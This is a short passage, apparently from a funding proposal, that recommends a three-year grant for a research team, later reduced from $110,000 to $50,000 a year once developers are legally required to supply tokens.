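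For this team, the best arrangement would be a three-year grant that starts immediately, with a legal duty for developers to supply the tokens added later. The grant would cost $110,000 a year at first. Once the duty took effect, the grant could fall to $50,000 a year, which would pay for the researcher.
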